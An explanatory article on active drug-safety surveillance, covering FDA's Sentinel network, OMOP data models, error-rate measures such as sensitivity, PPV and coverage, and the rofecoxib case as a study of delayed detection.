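# Active drug-safety surveillance in healthcare databases: Sentinel, OMOP and measured error rates

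## What is active drug-safety surveillance, and how is its accuracy measured?

Active drug-safety surveillance is the search of routinely collected health records for signs that a medicine already on sale harms some of the people who take it. Most of these records are claims data, the bills for visits, diagnoses, procedures and prescriptions that insurers hold. Others are electronic health records (EHRs) from hospitals and practices, which contain notes and test results that bills lack. The surveillance is called active because the older approach relies on waiting for doctors, patients and companies to report suspected side effects. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) searches health records through a network called the Sentinel System. Congress mandated the system in 2007, three years after the painkiller rofecoxib left the market because it raised the risk of heart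 attacks.

A surveillance method can mistakenly flag a harmless drug or miss a dangerous one. The Observational Medical Outcomes Partnership (OMOP), a research programme, set out to count both kinds of error by running the methods on drugs whose effects it treated as known.

### Why approval trials leave some harms undetected

Before approval, a company tests a new drug on fairly few people for a fairly short time. For drugs meant for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life, FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) recommends that 1,500 people take the drug, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year. The agency accepts in the same guidance that some risks will emerge only after approval, once tens of thousands or even millions of patients take the drug.

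The rule of three estimates how common a reaction could be and still not appear in a drug's trials. If each patient has probability p of having the reaction, the chance that none of n patients has it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which is the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate when no cases have been seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for n above 30, to surgeons who were claiming complication rates of zero. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has liver failure, the true rate may still be about 1 in 1,000, which would mean 2,000 cases among two million later users. With 1,500 people, the limit is 1 in 500. For a harm that takes a year to develop, only people treated for a year count. If there are 100 of them, the harm could affect 3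 in 100 patients without a single case in the trials.

The rule covers outcomes so unusual that one case would stand out. When an outcome is common, a real increase can be mistaken for chance. For example, a trial might give 1,500 people a drug and 1,500 a placebo. If the ordinary heart-attack rate is 1% and the drug raises it by half, we would expect 22 or 23 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Chance alone produces a gap that large quite often, yet the drug would be causing five extra heart attacks per 1,000 patients, five times the rate of liver failure in the earlier example.

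Trial participants also differ from later patients. The FDA (2024) notes in its best-practice document for its safety reviewers that data on older people are typically limited at approval, although their weaker kidneys can let a drug build up and their other medicines can interact with it. In *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, Duijnhoven, Straus and colleagues (2013) examined drugs approved in Europe between 2000 and 2010 and found that too few patients had been studied to judge the safety of those meant for long-term use.

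Safety actions are common after a drug is approved. Of the 222 novel drugs that FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, 32% later had a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a US label), a withdrawal for safety reasons or an FDA safety communication. This count is cited in *FDA's Role in Postmarketing Drug Safety Surveillance*, a training talk by Kim, an FDA safety evaluator. It covers only regulatory actions, so it leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

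### Spontaneous reports and their limits

A spontaneous report is a voluntary report that a drug may have harmed a patient. Health professionals, patients and relatives can send one to FDA or to the manufacturer, which must by law forward certain reports to FDA. According to Kim, about 95% of reports reach FDA through manufacturers. FDA had received more than 21 million reports by the end of 2020.

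The FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) held these reports until 11 March 2026, when the agency moved the data to a successor, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), according to FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks*. The new system is to cover every type of product that FDA regulates, from vaccines to pet food. FDA used to process about 6 million reports a year across seven databases, and it now promises to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. This makes the reports easier to access but no more reliable. On its AEMS page, FDA still warns that many reports are duplicates or incomplete, that nobody has verified their contents, and that they cannot show how often an event occurs.

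The consumer form asks about the patient, the product, the event and the person reporting. A reviewer can learn much more from some answers than from others. Kim contrasts a poor and a good version of one case, and only the good one lets a reviewer judge whether the drug was responsible. In the poor version, a man took Drug X for a skin infection and developed a low platelet count on an unknown date. The good version gives his age, his illnesses and his other medicines, and records that his platelets were normal on the day he started the drug. Fourteen days later he arrived at the emergency room bruised and bleeding, with a count of 7,000 against a normal minimum of 150,000. Five days after he stopped the drug, his results had returned to their starting level.

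Even a perfect report lacks a denominator, the number of people who took the drug and stayed well. FDA can divide the number of reports by an estimate of prescriptions dispensed, but the agency cautions that this "reporting ratio" is not an incidence rate. The report and prescription counts come from different sources, and many events are never reported.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries to estimate how many reactions go unreported. Each study made it possible to compare the reactions that researchers found by intensive data collection with those that had reached a reporting system. The median share that went unreported was 94%. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

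The share of cases that go unreported varies, so analysts can't correct for it by multiplying every count by the same factor. In the middle half of the review's estimates, 82% to 98% of cases went unreported, so 90 reports might represent 500 cases or 4,500. Kim lists media attention, lawsuits and a drug's time on the market among the things that affect reporting, so a jump in reports may follow a news story rather than a change in harm. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) still calls underreporting a major limitation of voluntary reporting.

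Analysts partly work around the missing denominator with disproportionality analysis. They compare the share of one drug's reports that mention an outcome with the share for other drugs. If 4% of the reports on a drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of the reports on other drugs, the ratio is 4, and analysts flag the drug and outcome for review.

Such a ratio describes reports, not patients, so FDA treats it as a source of hypotheses, and an unremarkable ratio does not show that a drug is safe. At best, the ratio yields a signal, which is evidence that a drug may cause a harm. A signal is strong enough to call for investigation, but it is not proof.

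Spontaneous reports work best for events that are rare and follow soon after the first doses. When a disease hardly ever occurs without a drug, a few well-documented cases can be nearly enough to show that the drug caused it. FDA gives the example of a rare brain infection in psoriasis patients who took efalizumab. Spontaneous reports work less well for heart attacks in 65-year-olds, because doctors expect some at that age and few would suspect a painkiller.

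### What claims and health records add

A drug's harms can show up in insurance claims data even when nobody suspects the drug. The pharmacy's bill shows who received the drug and when, the hospital's bill shows any later diagnosis, and the insurer's membership file shows who was insured throughout and had no such diagnosis. Suppose the files contain 50,000 people who started drug A and 50,000 who started drug B for the same complaint, and that within a year 100 of the first group and 50 of the second went to hospital with a heart attack. The rates are 2 and 1 per 1,000. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a relative risk of 2, where 1 would mean no difference between the drugs.

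The records also have faults because insurers and hospitals collect them to settle bills and care for patients, not to study drugs. A heart-attack code may mean only that a doctor wanted to rule one out. A patient may fill a prescription but never take the drug. Aspirin bought at a supermarket doesn't generate a claim, and claims seldom show who smokes. EHRs fill some of these gaps, but they can miss care that a patient receives at a different hospital.

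A more serious problem is that no one assigned the drugs at random. If doctors preferred drug A for patients with weaker hearts, those patients would have had more heart attacks on either drug, and their illness would explain some or all of the relative risk of 2. This problem, in which a difference between patients is mistaken for an effect of the drug, is called confounding, and a larger database does not remove it.

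Analysts use these records for three tasks, each of which requires different things of a method. Finding an unsuspected harm means screening many drugs against many outcomes without knowing in advance which pairs matter. Testing a suspected harm starts from a single pair, often one first noticed in spontaneous reports, so the analyst can choose a comparison group and outcome definition that suit it. Estimating a harm's size requires a trustworthy number, because a 10% increase in risk and a fivefold increase call for different decisions.

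*Broadening the reach of the FDA Sentinel system* (2021) describes Sentinel as both searching for unsuspected harms and testing existing hypotheses. In practice, claims and similar data have mostly been used for testing. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* (2025) counts 43 studies published over 20 years that used US claims to look for new signals. It concludes that such searches have not become routine, because the methods have not performed convincingly enough and researchers do not agree on which is best.

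### Measuring how often a method is wrong

Researchers test a method on a reference set of drug-outcome pairs for which they already know the answer. The set consists of positive controls, where specialists accept that the drug causes the outcome, and negative controls, where they believe it does not. The researchers run the method on every pair and count its mistakes. Here are invented results for 100 pairs of each kind.

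| | Drug causes the outcome | Drug does not cause it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method flags the pair | 70 | 10 | 80 |
| Method does not flag it | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of real harms that the method flags, here 70%. The 30 harms it misses are false negatives. Specificity is the share of harmless pairs that it leaves unflagged, here 90%. The 10 pairs it wrongly flags are false positives. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct, here 70 out of 80, or 87.5%.

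That last figure holds only for this mixture of pairs. Half of the invented reference set is harmful by design, whereas most pairs in a real screening exercise are harmless. If the same method screened 1,000 pairs, of which 20 were real harms, it would flag 14 of the 20 and 10% of the other 980, which is 98 pairs. Sensitivity and specificity would be unchanged, but PPV would drop to 14 out of 112, or 12.5%, so seven of every eight investigations would concern a harmless pair. A method can therefore be good enough to test one well-founded suspicion but nearly useless for open-ended screening.

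Sensitivity and specificity depend on the threshold the analyst chooses. Flagging every relative risk above 1.5 catches more real harms than flagging only those above 2, but it also raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen positive control higher than a randomly chosen negative one. For example, if two positive controls score 3.0 and 1.4 and two negative controls score 1.6 and 0.9, the positive control scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

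AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a method doubled every relative risk, its AUC would stay the same but the size of every estimate would be wrong, so the estimates need a separate check. Analysts usually publish a relative risk with a 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true value in 95 of 100 studies. Coverage is the percentage of intervals that do contain the true value. It is easy to measure with negative controls, because their true relative risk is assumed to be 1. If only 80 of 100 intervals include 1, coverage is 80%, and the intervals exclude the true value four times as often as they should. Coverage is usually too low because a confidence interval allows for chance but not for confounding. More patients make the interval narrower without moving it towards the true value, so coverage can get worse as a database grows.

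All of these figures also depend on the reference set. *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (2025) points out that only a minority of existing sets include harms dated to when they were still emerging, and that doctors report and record a well-established reaction differently from a new one. For instance, once a label warns of liver damage, doctors order liver tests and record the results. A method that detects the damage in those records might have missed it before the warning, when detection would have been most useful.

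## Why did rofecoxib stay on sale for five years?

Rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, pushed Congress towards active surveillance. FDA approved it in 1999. Older anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen and naproxen block two forms of an enzyme, COX-1 and COX-2. Blocking COX-2 eases pain and swelling, but blocking COX-1 weakens the stomach's lining and can cause ulcers. Rofecoxib blocks COX-2 and largely spares COX-1, so Merck marketed it as safer for the stomach. Sales reached $2.5 billion in 2003. By the time Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, an estimated 80 million people had taken it.

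### A trial with two explanations

Strong evidence of harm reached FDA in June 2000, in the results of a Merck trial called VIGOR. The trial gave 4,047 people with rheumatoid arthritis 50 mg of rofecoxib a day and another 4,029 people 1,000 mg of naproxen, for up to 56 weeks. Merck had designed it to compare damage to the stomach and gut. According to FDA's files, about 0.5% of the rofecoxib group had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of the naproxen group.

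Nobody in VIGOR took a placebo, so a ratio of 5 could mean that rofecoxib multiplied the risk by five, that naproxen cut it by 80%, or that both drugs contributed. The trial's investigators presented the result as a benefit of naproxen, which stops blood platelets from clumping, much as aspirin does. But harm from rofecoxib was also biologically plausible, because researchers had known since the mid-1990s that it lowers the body's production of prostacyclin, a substance that widens blood vessels and keeps platelets from clumping.

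*Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib* (Jüni, Nartey and colleagues, 2004) tested the naproxen explanation by pooling 11 observational studies. People taking naproxen had 0.86 times the usual risk of a heart attack (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.99). If that figure is right, rofecoxib would still have had to multiply the risk by 5 × 0.86, or 4.3, to produce the VIGOR result. The studies Merck funded showed more protection than the others. But nobody could have done this calculation with any confidence in 2000, because ten of the 11 studies came out in 2002 or later and the early ones gave conflicting results.

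### From the first database studies to the withdrawal

Health records could help make up for the missing placebo group because they include people who took neither drug. Researchers at Vanderbilt University used records from Tennessee Medicaid, a public insurance programme for people on low incomes. According to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a consumer newsletter on drug safety, they compared 24,132 people on rofecoxib with 151,728 on other painkillers and 202,916 on none. In 2002 they reported a higher risk of serious heart disease at doses above 25 mg a day. A Canadian study of older people in 2003 found no increase, but it did not examine high doses separately. In 2004 a study of more than 54,000 Americans aged 65 or over linked high doses to a greater risk of heart attack than celecoxib, a rival COX-2 drug.

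Merck added a warning about heart attacks and strokes to the US label in April 2002, nearly two years after FDA received the VIGOR results. The company did not accept that observational studies could prove the risk. ISPE's *The Fall of Vioxx (rofecoxib) and the Birth of Modern Pharmacoepidemiology*, a talk from the professional society for this kind of research, describes sceptics who denied that such studies could rigorously demonstrate any risk.

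The argument over rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk ended with APPROVe, a placebo-controlled trial that Merck had started to test whether 25 mg a day would stop colon polyps from coming back. Among its 2,586 patients, 46 in the rofecoxib group had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event during 3,059 patient-years of follow-up (1.50 per 100 patient-years), compared with 26 in the placebo group during 3,327 patient-years (0.78 per 100). The relative risk was 1.92 (1.19 to 3.11). The cardiologist Eric Topol, who attacked both Merck and FDA in *Failing the Public Health* (Topol, 2004), pointed out that the risk came to light "only by happenstance", in a trial that excluded people with heart disease.

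Merck said the risk rose only after 18 months of treatment. Event rates in the rofecoxib and placebo groups had been similar until then, but there were too few early events to rule out a difference. The investigators' final analysis, published in 2008 with longer follow-up, included 59 events in the rofecoxib group and 34 in the placebo group. HealthDay reported that the relative risk had stayed broadly the same over time.

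### The Kaiser Permanente study and the estimate of 88,000 to 140,000 cases

David Graham, an FDA drug-safety official, had meanwhile been studying the records of Kaiser Permanente, which insures and treats more than 6 million Californians. He and his colleagues published the results in early 2005. Among 1.39 million people who had received an anti-inflammatory painkiller between 1999 and 2001, they found 8,143 who had a heart attack or died suddenly of heart disease. For each case, they chose up to four controls, who were other painkiller users of the same age, sex and region who had not yet had such an event. They compared which drugs the cases and controls were taking on the date of the event.

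Compared with celecoxib, rofecoxib had an odds ratio of 1.59 (1.10 to 2.32), which in a study of this design can be read much like a relative risk. Above 25 mg a day the ratio was 3.58, but this was based on only ten cases and eight controls, and the interval was wide (1.27 to 10.11). Compared with people who had stopped taking such painkillers more than 60 days earlier, rofecoxib had a ratio of 1.34 for all doses combined, with an interval that included 1 (0.98 to 1.82). The study covered well over a million people, but only 26,748 of them had taken rofecoxib.

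The same paper contains the best-known estimate of the harm, 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Graham and his colleagues used relative risks from Merck's trials, 5 for high doses and 2 for standard doses, rather than their own odds ratios. They applied these to the 106.7 million prescriptions that US pharmacies had dispensed, 17.6% of them for high doses. The low estimate assumed an ordinary rate of 7.9 heart attacks per 1,000 people a year and the high estimate assumed 12.4, both from earlier studies of people taking similar painkillers.

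These inputs reproduce the published range if each prescription lasted about 25 days, for a total of 7.3 million years of treatment. At the low rate, 1.3 million years on a high dose would cause about 40,600 extra cases, because a relative risk of 5 means four extra cases for every one expected. Six million years on a standard dose would add about 47,600. Replacing these relative risks with the Kaiser odds ratios against former users, 3.00 for high doses and 1.23 for standard ones, gives roughly 31,000 to 49,000 extra cases. The true number could be well below the one usually quoted and still be in the tens of thousands.

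### Why spontaneous reports gave no clear warning

Spontaneous reports work poorly for common events, and heart attacks were common among rofecoxib users. More than 40% of the users in the Tennessee records had a history of cardiovascular disease, and about 12 in 1,000 users had a heart attack each year. A doctor with 50 such patients would expect one heart attack every 20 months. If the drug doubled the risk, the doctor would see one every 10 months, a change too small to stand out in a single practice.

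Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, examined the reports in VigiBase, the World Health Organization's international collection. The first report linking rofecoxib to an acute heart attack arrived in the last quarter of 2003. The reports did not reach the statistical threshold for a signal until the last quarter of 2004, after the drug was withdrawn. VigiBase eventually held 2,422 such reports, and 93% described heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal. Publicity and lawsuits probably prompted many people to report events from years earlier.

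That comparison may make spontaneous reports look slower than they were, because the search terms that Patadia and colleagues list include "acute myocardial infarction" but not plain "myocardial infarction", which is a separate term in the coding dictionary. *Reverse translation of adverse event reports*, an analysis of reports to FDA, found that heart attacks and strokes made up a large share of the rofecoxib reports from 1999 onwards. Most early reports came from physicians. After the VIGOR results were published, the number from physicians stayed level while the number from lawyers grew. However, reports on celecoxib had a similar pattern, so a reviewer would have struggled to tell whether the reports reflected a drug's effect or the age and health of people with arthritis.

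### Would databases have caught it sooner?

Several teams have used old records to estimate when a surveillance system would have raised an alarm. In *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks*, Brown and colleagues (2007) applied sequential testing to claims from nine US health plans. This method lets analysts check data repeatedly as they accumulate without inflating the overall rate of false alarms. They tested five drug-outcome pairs with a known link and two negative controls. Four of the five known pairs produced a signal, between 13 and 39 months after surveillance began, and neither negative control did.

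Counting 13 to 39 months from rofecoxib's launch in May 1999 gives a range of June 2000 to August 2002. Because the 13 to 39 months cover different drugs, they are a rough guide to how fast such a system might work, not an estimate of when it would have flagged rofecoxib. Two negative controls are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate well, since a method that wrongly flagged 30% of harmless pairs would still pass both tests about half the time.

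Patadia and colleagues found an earlier signal in seven databases from four European countries, covering about 30 million people. In the third quarter of 2000, soon after rofecoxib came into use there, its users had 4.5 times the heart-attack rate of non-users (2.84 to 6.72), well above the team's signal threshold of 2. But the method did not correct for confounding, and people who need a strong painkiller for arthritis tend to be older and sicker than people who don't. The relative risk fell to between 3 and 4 in 2001 and later settled near 2, close to the result of the placebo-controlled trial. Some of the early excess may therefore reflect which patients received the drug first. They also note that records can take six months to a year to reach analysts, which would have delayed the signal until 2001.

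Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) dealt with confounding more directly in the most recent reconstruction, *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*. They studied people in UK general practice who had received rofecoxib at least once. The outcome was a first heart attack, stroke or diagnosis of heart failure. They first compared current with past users, much as Graham's team had done. The result was statistically significant only with three years of data, when the adjusted ratio was 1.46 (1.18 to 1.81). With two years, the ratio was 1.48, but there were too few cases to exclude chance (0.95 to 2.32).

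The UK team then compared each patient's rofecoxib use at different times. If rofecoxib causes heart attacks, patients should be more likely to have been taking it in the three months before the event than in earlier three-month periods. This design removes the effect of fixed differences between patients, such as sex or family history, and it gave a signal after two years, with a ratio of 3.94 (1.88 to 8.25). However, changes in prescribing can bias the result. While a drug's sales are rising, patients are more likely to be taking it in later periods than in earlier ones, even if it is harmless. Rofecoxib was new in those two years, so this bias is more likely to have enlarged the earliest signal than later ones. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite a Danish study that used a related design, adjusted for such trends, and found a signal after 1.5 years, compared with 3.5 years for a conventional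 comparison of users and non-users.

In *The Tell-Tale Heart*, Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007) looked for a change in the overall rate of heart attacks in a Massachusetts hospital population after the two COX-2 drugs came on sale, and reported an association with both. This kind of analysis needs very little data, but it cannot show that the additional heart attacks were in patients taking the drugs.

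All of these teams knew which drug and outcome to examine. A system running in 2000 would have been monitoring many other drug-outcome pairs, and a relative risk of 2 for rofecoxib might have been one of dozens of flags. The reconstructions make it likely that the records held a detectable excess risk by 2001 or 2002, but they don't show whether anyone would have picked it out and believed it.

### A failure to detect or a failure to act

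None of the dated rofecoxib signals in these reconstructions comes before June 2000, when FDA already had the results of VIGOR. Critics of Merck and the agency therefore argue that both had enough warning. Jüni and colleagues made this case by pooling the trials of rofecoxib in arthritis and back pain in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, the trials included 20,742 patients and 52 heart attacks, and the relative risk of heart attack with rofecoxib was 2.30 (1.22 to 4.33). Later trials barely changed this estimate. The team concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

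VIGOR supplied 24 of the 52 heart attacks in the pooled figure, so the figure is not independent of VIGOR's result. The trials before VIGOR showed no clear excess. In the final data, the relative risk was 2.93 against naproxen but 1.04 against placebo (interval 0.34 to 3.12). The trials were too small to show whether those two results really differed. Someone who believed in 2000 that naproxen protected the heart could have read the same numbers as support.

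Researchers later pooled all 30 of Merck's placebo-controlled trials of rofecoxib, 21 of which had finished by December 2000. In those 21, deaths and clotting events were about twice as frequent with rofecoxib as with placebo, although there were too few to rule out chance. Naproxen could not explain this difference, and it was a reason to run a large trial of heart safety at once, or to limit use of the drug until there was an answer.

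Databases could have helped most with this narrower question. After VIGOR raised the suspicion, a database comparison of rofecoxib with celecoxib, or with no painkiller, could have tested the naproxen explanation within a year or two. But faster analysis would not have been enough, because Merck had rejected the database studies that did appear, and FDA could withdraw a drug's approval but had to negotiate the wording of a warning with the company.

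### How Congress responded

In November 2004 Graham told the Senate Finance Committee that FDA was "incapable of protecting America against another Vioxx", as the Congressional Research Service's *Drug Safety and Effectiveness* (2007) recounts. Three months later, FDA's advisers agreed unanimously that the COX-2 drugs rofecoxib, celecoxib and valdecoxib all raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Most of the advisers still favoured allowing sales, with strong warnings and limits on advertising, because the likely benefits outweighed the risks for some patients.

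By then, FDA had announced that it would sponsor a review of the drug-safety system by the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government. The institute's September 2006 report, *The Future of Drug Safety*, addressed both failures by calling for more research in large health databases and for more money and stronger legal powers for FDA.

Congress acted on both in the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of September 2007. The Act gave FDA the power to order label changes and, if the agency's own surveillance could not answer the question, to require a company to study a suspected harm after approval. It also required FDA to build a system for analysing health records from many sources, with data on at least 25 million patients by July 2010 and 100 million by July 2012. Congress set no target for the share of real harms the system should detect and no limit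 on false alarms.

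## How does Sentinel query records it does not hold?

FDA met the 2007 mandate by querying health records that insurers and health systems keep themselves. It sends these organisations a question as a computer program, and they send back totals. Sentinel calls them data partners, and Apata, Mwidau and colleagues count 13 of them in a poster. The Sentinel Initiative lists the insurers Aetna, Elevance Health and Humana among its collaborators, along with Duke University for data from Medicaid and from Medicare, the public programme for older Americans.

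### One query from start to finish

Suppose FDA wants to know whether drug A causes more heart attacks than drug B. Its analysts first translate the question into the codes that appear on bills. Drug A (the exposure) and drug B (the comparator) each become a list of pharmacy codes covering every brand, strength and package. Heart attack (the outcome) becomes a set of diagnosis codes, often with a further requirement such as an overnight hospital stay. The analysts also decide who qualifies for the study. They might require six months of both drug and medical insurance before the first prescription, because a missing bill means little if the insurer would never have received it.

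FDA passes the design to the Sentinel Operations Center, which prepares the program and sends it to each partner. Usually the center fills in the settings of a reusable tool instead of writing new code. Each partner runs the program behind its own firewall and returns the results through a secure file-sharing system, according to FDA's (2025) privacy assessment for Sentinel.

The same program works at every partner because each has already converted its data to the Sentinel Common Data Model, a shared format of 18 tables. Whenever a partner refreshes its data, it first runs software that checks more than 900 features of the new copy and lists errors to fix, according to the Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025).

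The results are normally totals for groups of people. FDA's *CDER Conversation* gives the example of the number of people aged 18 to 45 with asthma who had a prescription for albuterol. If a study needs information on individuals, the partner removes names and other direct identifiers before sending it.

The Operations Center then pools the results, which takes more than adding them up. In this invented example, insurer 1 has older members than insurer 2, and its doctors prefer drug A.

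| | Drug A users | Heart attacks on A | Drug B users | Heart attacks on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer 1 | 30,000 | 90 | 10,000 | 30 |
| Insurer 2 | 10,000 | 10 | 30,000 | 30 |
| Total | 40,000 | 100 | 40,000 | 60 |

Both drugs have a rate of 3 heart attacks per 1,000 users at insurer 1 and 1 per 1,000 at insurer 2. Yet the combined totals give 2.5 per 1,000 for drug A and 1.5 for drug B, a relative risk of 1.67 between two drugs that do not differ. Analysts avoid this error by comparing the drugs within each partner and then combining the comparisons.

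### What the design protects and what it costs

The 2007 Act bars FDA from disclosing identifiable health information when it presents safety findings. Leaving the records with the partners reduces how much of this information has to be shared. It also lets insurers, some of which compete with one another, keep control of data they regard as theirs. Finally, it keeps the records with the people who run each data system, who know its quirks and are best placed to explain an odd result. For example, a sudden drop in prescriptions might mean that an insurer changed its pharmacy contractor, not that patients stopped treatment.

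One drawback is that the data can be months old. On 19 February 2016, the Operations Center sent out a request about children with diabetes in 15 health plans. The data in the Sentinel Initiative's report on that request end on 31 March 2015, almost 11 months earlier, so the report could not have shown a harm that began in the summer of 2015.

The same request measured how long the children stayed insured after their diagnosis. A study usually can't follow patients after they change insurer, because their later bills go to another company, perhaps one outside the network. This matters little for a reaction that appears within weeks, but much more for cancer, which can take years to develop.

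Analysts also cannot explore the data freely. In its *Update on Facilitation of Public and Sponsor Access to the Sentinel System's Distributed Data Network*, FDA states that it has no direct access to the partners' records. To investigate a strange total or test a new idea, an analyst has to ask the partner about it or send another program.

### How many people the network covers

As of April 2024, Sentinel's database contained over 371 million patient identifiers, more than the population of the United States. The Sentinel Initiative's *Key Database Statistics* explains that the count is this high partly because people may receive a new identifier each time they change health plans. The count also goes back to 2000, so it includes people who have since died or left, and it includes anyone who had combined drug and medical insurance for even a single day. Without the insurance requirement,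 the total was 500.1 million.

The 371 million identifiers had 1.3 billion person-years of data, an average of about three and a half years each. The number of people then accruing new data, 128.7 million, is a better guide to how many people Sentinel can monitor. Even this may overstate how many people it has recent data on, because Apata and colleagues count only 69 million members enrolled in 2023. They do not explain the gap in their poster, but one likely reason is that some partners' data ended before that year.

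The method of counting also affects whether FDA met Congress's target of 100 million patients by July 2012. Mini-Sentinel, the pilot programme, held about 160 million identifiers that month. But its data covered 4.5 billion person-months of insurance over a little more than 12 years, an average of roughly 31 million people at any one time. The number covered at once was probably higher by the end of the period, since some plans supplied data for only part of it.

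The database has since grown. Using data that run into 2025, the Sentinel Initiative reports 405.0 million identifiers with both kinds of insurance and 138.7 million people accruing data.

### How a billing code becomes an outcome

A heart-attack code may record only a suspicion, so analysts use an algorithm, a rule that states which codes count and under what conditions. A simple one might count every hospital stay with a heart attack as the main diagnosis. To test it, researchers obtain the medical charts for a sample of the stays it picks out. Doctors then review the symptoms, blood tests and heart tracings to decide whether each patient had a heart attack. The share they confirm is the algorithm's positive predictive value (PPV).

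False cases can hide a real harm. In the first section's invented example, 100 of 50,000 people on drug A and 50 of 50,000 on drug B had a heart attack, for a relative risk of 2. Suppose the algorithm finds all of these but also counts 15 false cases in each group. Doctors would confirm 150 of the 180 cases, giving a PPV of 83%, and the relative risk would fall to 1.77 (115 divided by 65).

Missed cases distort that ratio less. If the algorithm identified no false cases but missed 30% of the real heart attacks in each group, it would find 70 and 35, and the relative risk would still be 2. The estimate of extra heart attacks would drop from 1 per 1,000 users to 0.7, and the confidence interval would be wider because there would be fewer cases. Both calculations assume that the errors affect the two drugs equally. If doctors tested users of drug A more often, for example, they would find more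 of that group's mild heart attacks and make the drug look worse than it is.

Researchers rarely measure an algorithm's sensitivity, partly for this reason and partly because reviewing enough charts is expensive. Measuring PPV requires charts only for patients the algorithm flagged, while measuring sensitivity also requires searching for heart attacks among everyone else. If 1 person in 1,000 has a heart attack and the algorithm misses a fifth of them, it misses about one case per 5,000 people. Finding 20 missed cases in a random sample would therefore take about 100,000 charts. Researchers can review fewer charts by checking only patients with related codes, such as those for chest pain, but they then overlook heart attacks in patients without those codes.

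A good PPV in one group of patients may not hold in another. The Sentinel Operations Center cites an algorithm for progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), the rare brain infection that occurred in users of efalizumab. Its PPV was 90.0% (95% confidence interval 81.7% to 98.3%), consistent with 45 confirmed cases out of 50. FDA still judged the algorithm too imprecise for studies of people with multiple sclerosis and wanted either a chart review or an algorithm developed in those patients. Multiple sclerosis also damages the brain, so a code for PML in these patients is more likely to reflect a suspicion that later proved wrong.

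### Two ways to standardise the codes

OMOP created a different common data model, which the research network OHDSI now maintains. Both models arrange data in standard tables. Sentinel's keeps the codes the hospital or pharmacy originally used, while OMOP's also maps them to a shared vocabulary, so different codes for the same condition are recorded as the same concept.

American hospitals changed their diagnosis codes in October 2015, and the codes for heart attacks now begin with I21 instead of 410. An analyst using Sentinel's model has to list both sets of codes to study heart attacks over a period that spans the change. With OMOP's model, whoever converts the data maps both sets to the concept of a heart attack once, and later analysts search for that concept. This advantage is greater when databases come from several countries. The European Medicines Agency's network, DARWIN EU, uses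 OMOP's model to run studies across European databases whose original codes differ.

The Sentinel Operations Center argues for keeping the original codes because mapping can lose detail. For example, the older American coding system had separate codes for the first treatment of a heart attack and for later care of the same one. If the shared vocabulary lacks that distinction, an analyst could count a follow-up stay as a second heart attack. OMOP's tables can store the original code beside the mapped one, so an analyst can go back to it. But an algorithm that doctors have checked against charts is a list of original codes. After translation it may pick out slightly different patients, and its published PPV would then no longer strictly apply.

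### Linking bills to clinical records

Neither model can supply information that a bill never contained, such as a patient's weight. Sentinel has therefore built a second network, the Real-World Evidence Data Enterprise, which links insurance claims and EHRs for the same people. It covers more than 25 million people. Data from two companies, TriNetX and HealthVerity, cover about 21 million of them, and the records of four academic partners cover another 4.5 million. Researchers at the academic partners can also read doctors' free-text notes.

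Searching EHRs as well as claims can identify many more people. Slides from the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Sixteenth Annual Sentinel Initiative Public Workshop* (2024) describe a search for people who might have used cannabis products. EHRs and claims together identified 45,329 people, while claims alone would have identified 14,587.

Software that extracts facts from notes varies in accuracy. The Sentinel Operations Center describes a Vanderbilt University project that scored its software on a scale combining PPV and sensitivity, where 1 is perfect. The software scored about 0.77 for suicide attempts but only 0.31 for sleep-related behaviours.

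Twenty-five million people is also a small number for studying rare harms. In the workshop slides' example, about 1.5 million of 20 million people would have type 2 diabetes. About 26,000 of those would be taking a particular recently approved drug, and about 10,400 of them would meet a typical study's entry requirements. Over six months, a side effect that occurs in 2 per 1,000 people a year would produce about 10 cases. For a drug used in rheumatoid arthritis, a less common disease, the same calculation gives one case.

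The network can study more widely used drugs. In a demonstration study, researchers compared two classes of diabetes drug, SGLT2 inhibitors and DPP-4 inhibitors, in about 97,000 people. They identified acute pancreatitis from laboratory results and notes, and adjusted for alcohol, smoking and weight. The rate of pancreatitis with SGLT2 inhibitors was 0.85 times the rate with DPP-4 inhibitors (0.67 to 1.07), so a substantial increase in risk was unlikely.

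### Sentinel 3.0

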